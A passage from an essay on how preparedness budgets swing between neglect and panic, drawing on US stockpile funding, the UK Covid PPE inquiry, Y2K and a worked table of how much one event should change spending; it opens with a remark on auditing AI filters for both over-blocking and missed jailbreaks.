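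An independent audit would be most useful if the same people measured both errors, blocking legitimate requests and missing harmful ones, on the same version of a filter in the same month. A company that reports strong resistance to jailbreaks in June and fewer blocks in August has not shown that it achieved both at once.

### Neglect and panic

When people can't tell which mistake they made, they tend to go by recent experience, letting defences run down after quiet years and building too much after an incident.

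Emergency money from 2007 and 2009 paid for protective equipment in the American medical stockpile, but the 2009 pandemic used much of it up. GAO found no commitment above $1 million for such equipment from fiscal 2015 to 2019. In the next two years the government committed about $5.5 billion to protective equipment and ventilators. By February 2022 the stockpile held 626 million N95 respirators, about 50 times as many as in December 2019 and more than twice its goal of 300 million.

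Those figures oversimplify the pattern, because officials had too much of one item and too little of another at the same time. In 2022, while the stockpile was still serving a pandemic, it held 79 million gowns and coveralls against a goal of 265 million. Some defences also kept their funding in quiet years. Regular yearly funding rose from $522 million in 2013 to $845 million in 2022, and money for anthrax and smallpox drugs continued although neither disease had caused an emergency since 2001. The government is the main customer of the company that makes several of these drugs, and it must replace them when they expire, whereas masks had no such routine to protect their funding.

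British spending swung further. Knight's *Covid PPE frenzy squandered almost £10billion of taxpayers' money, damning inquiry finds* reports the Covid-19 Inquiry's finding that nearly £10 billion of the £14.9 billion spent on protective equipment was wasted. Courthouse News' *UK entered pandemic unprepared and wasted billions, Covid inquiry finds* lists overbuying and unusable equipment among the causes. Some of that waste came from buying in a hurry rather than from excessive fear. Ordering too much may have been sensible in April 2020, when officials didn't know which suppliers would deliver.

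The year 2000 problem doesn't fit the cycle, because governments and companies spent heavily before any disaster. Quiggin attributes this to blame, since a manager who skipped the repairs risked a lawsuit if anything failed, while nobody sued those who overspent. The danger also had a known date, so people didn't have quiet years in which to forget it.

A planner can calculate how much one event should change a budget. Suppose the yearly chance of a severe pandemic is either 2% or 10%, with each estimate equally likely to be right, so the average is 6%. Masks don't prevent pandemics from starting, so a decade without one is evidence for the lower estimate, unlike a quiet decade with a filter in place, which may be quiet because the filter worked.

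| What happens | Chance that the 10% figure is right | Average yearly chance | Change in spending under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 6% | – |
| Ten quiet years | 30% | 4.4% | Down 14% |
| A pandemic in the first year | 83% | 8.7% | Up 20% |

Ten years without a pandemic justify a modest cut in what the country spends to prepare for the next one, and a pandemic justifies a modest rise. Neither comes close to justifying a swing between almost nothing and billions. An incident can justify a larger change if it reveals something other than how likely such incidents are, such as that the warehouse can't deliver its supplies or that a filter has never worked. Officials who want the larger change should have to say what they learned.
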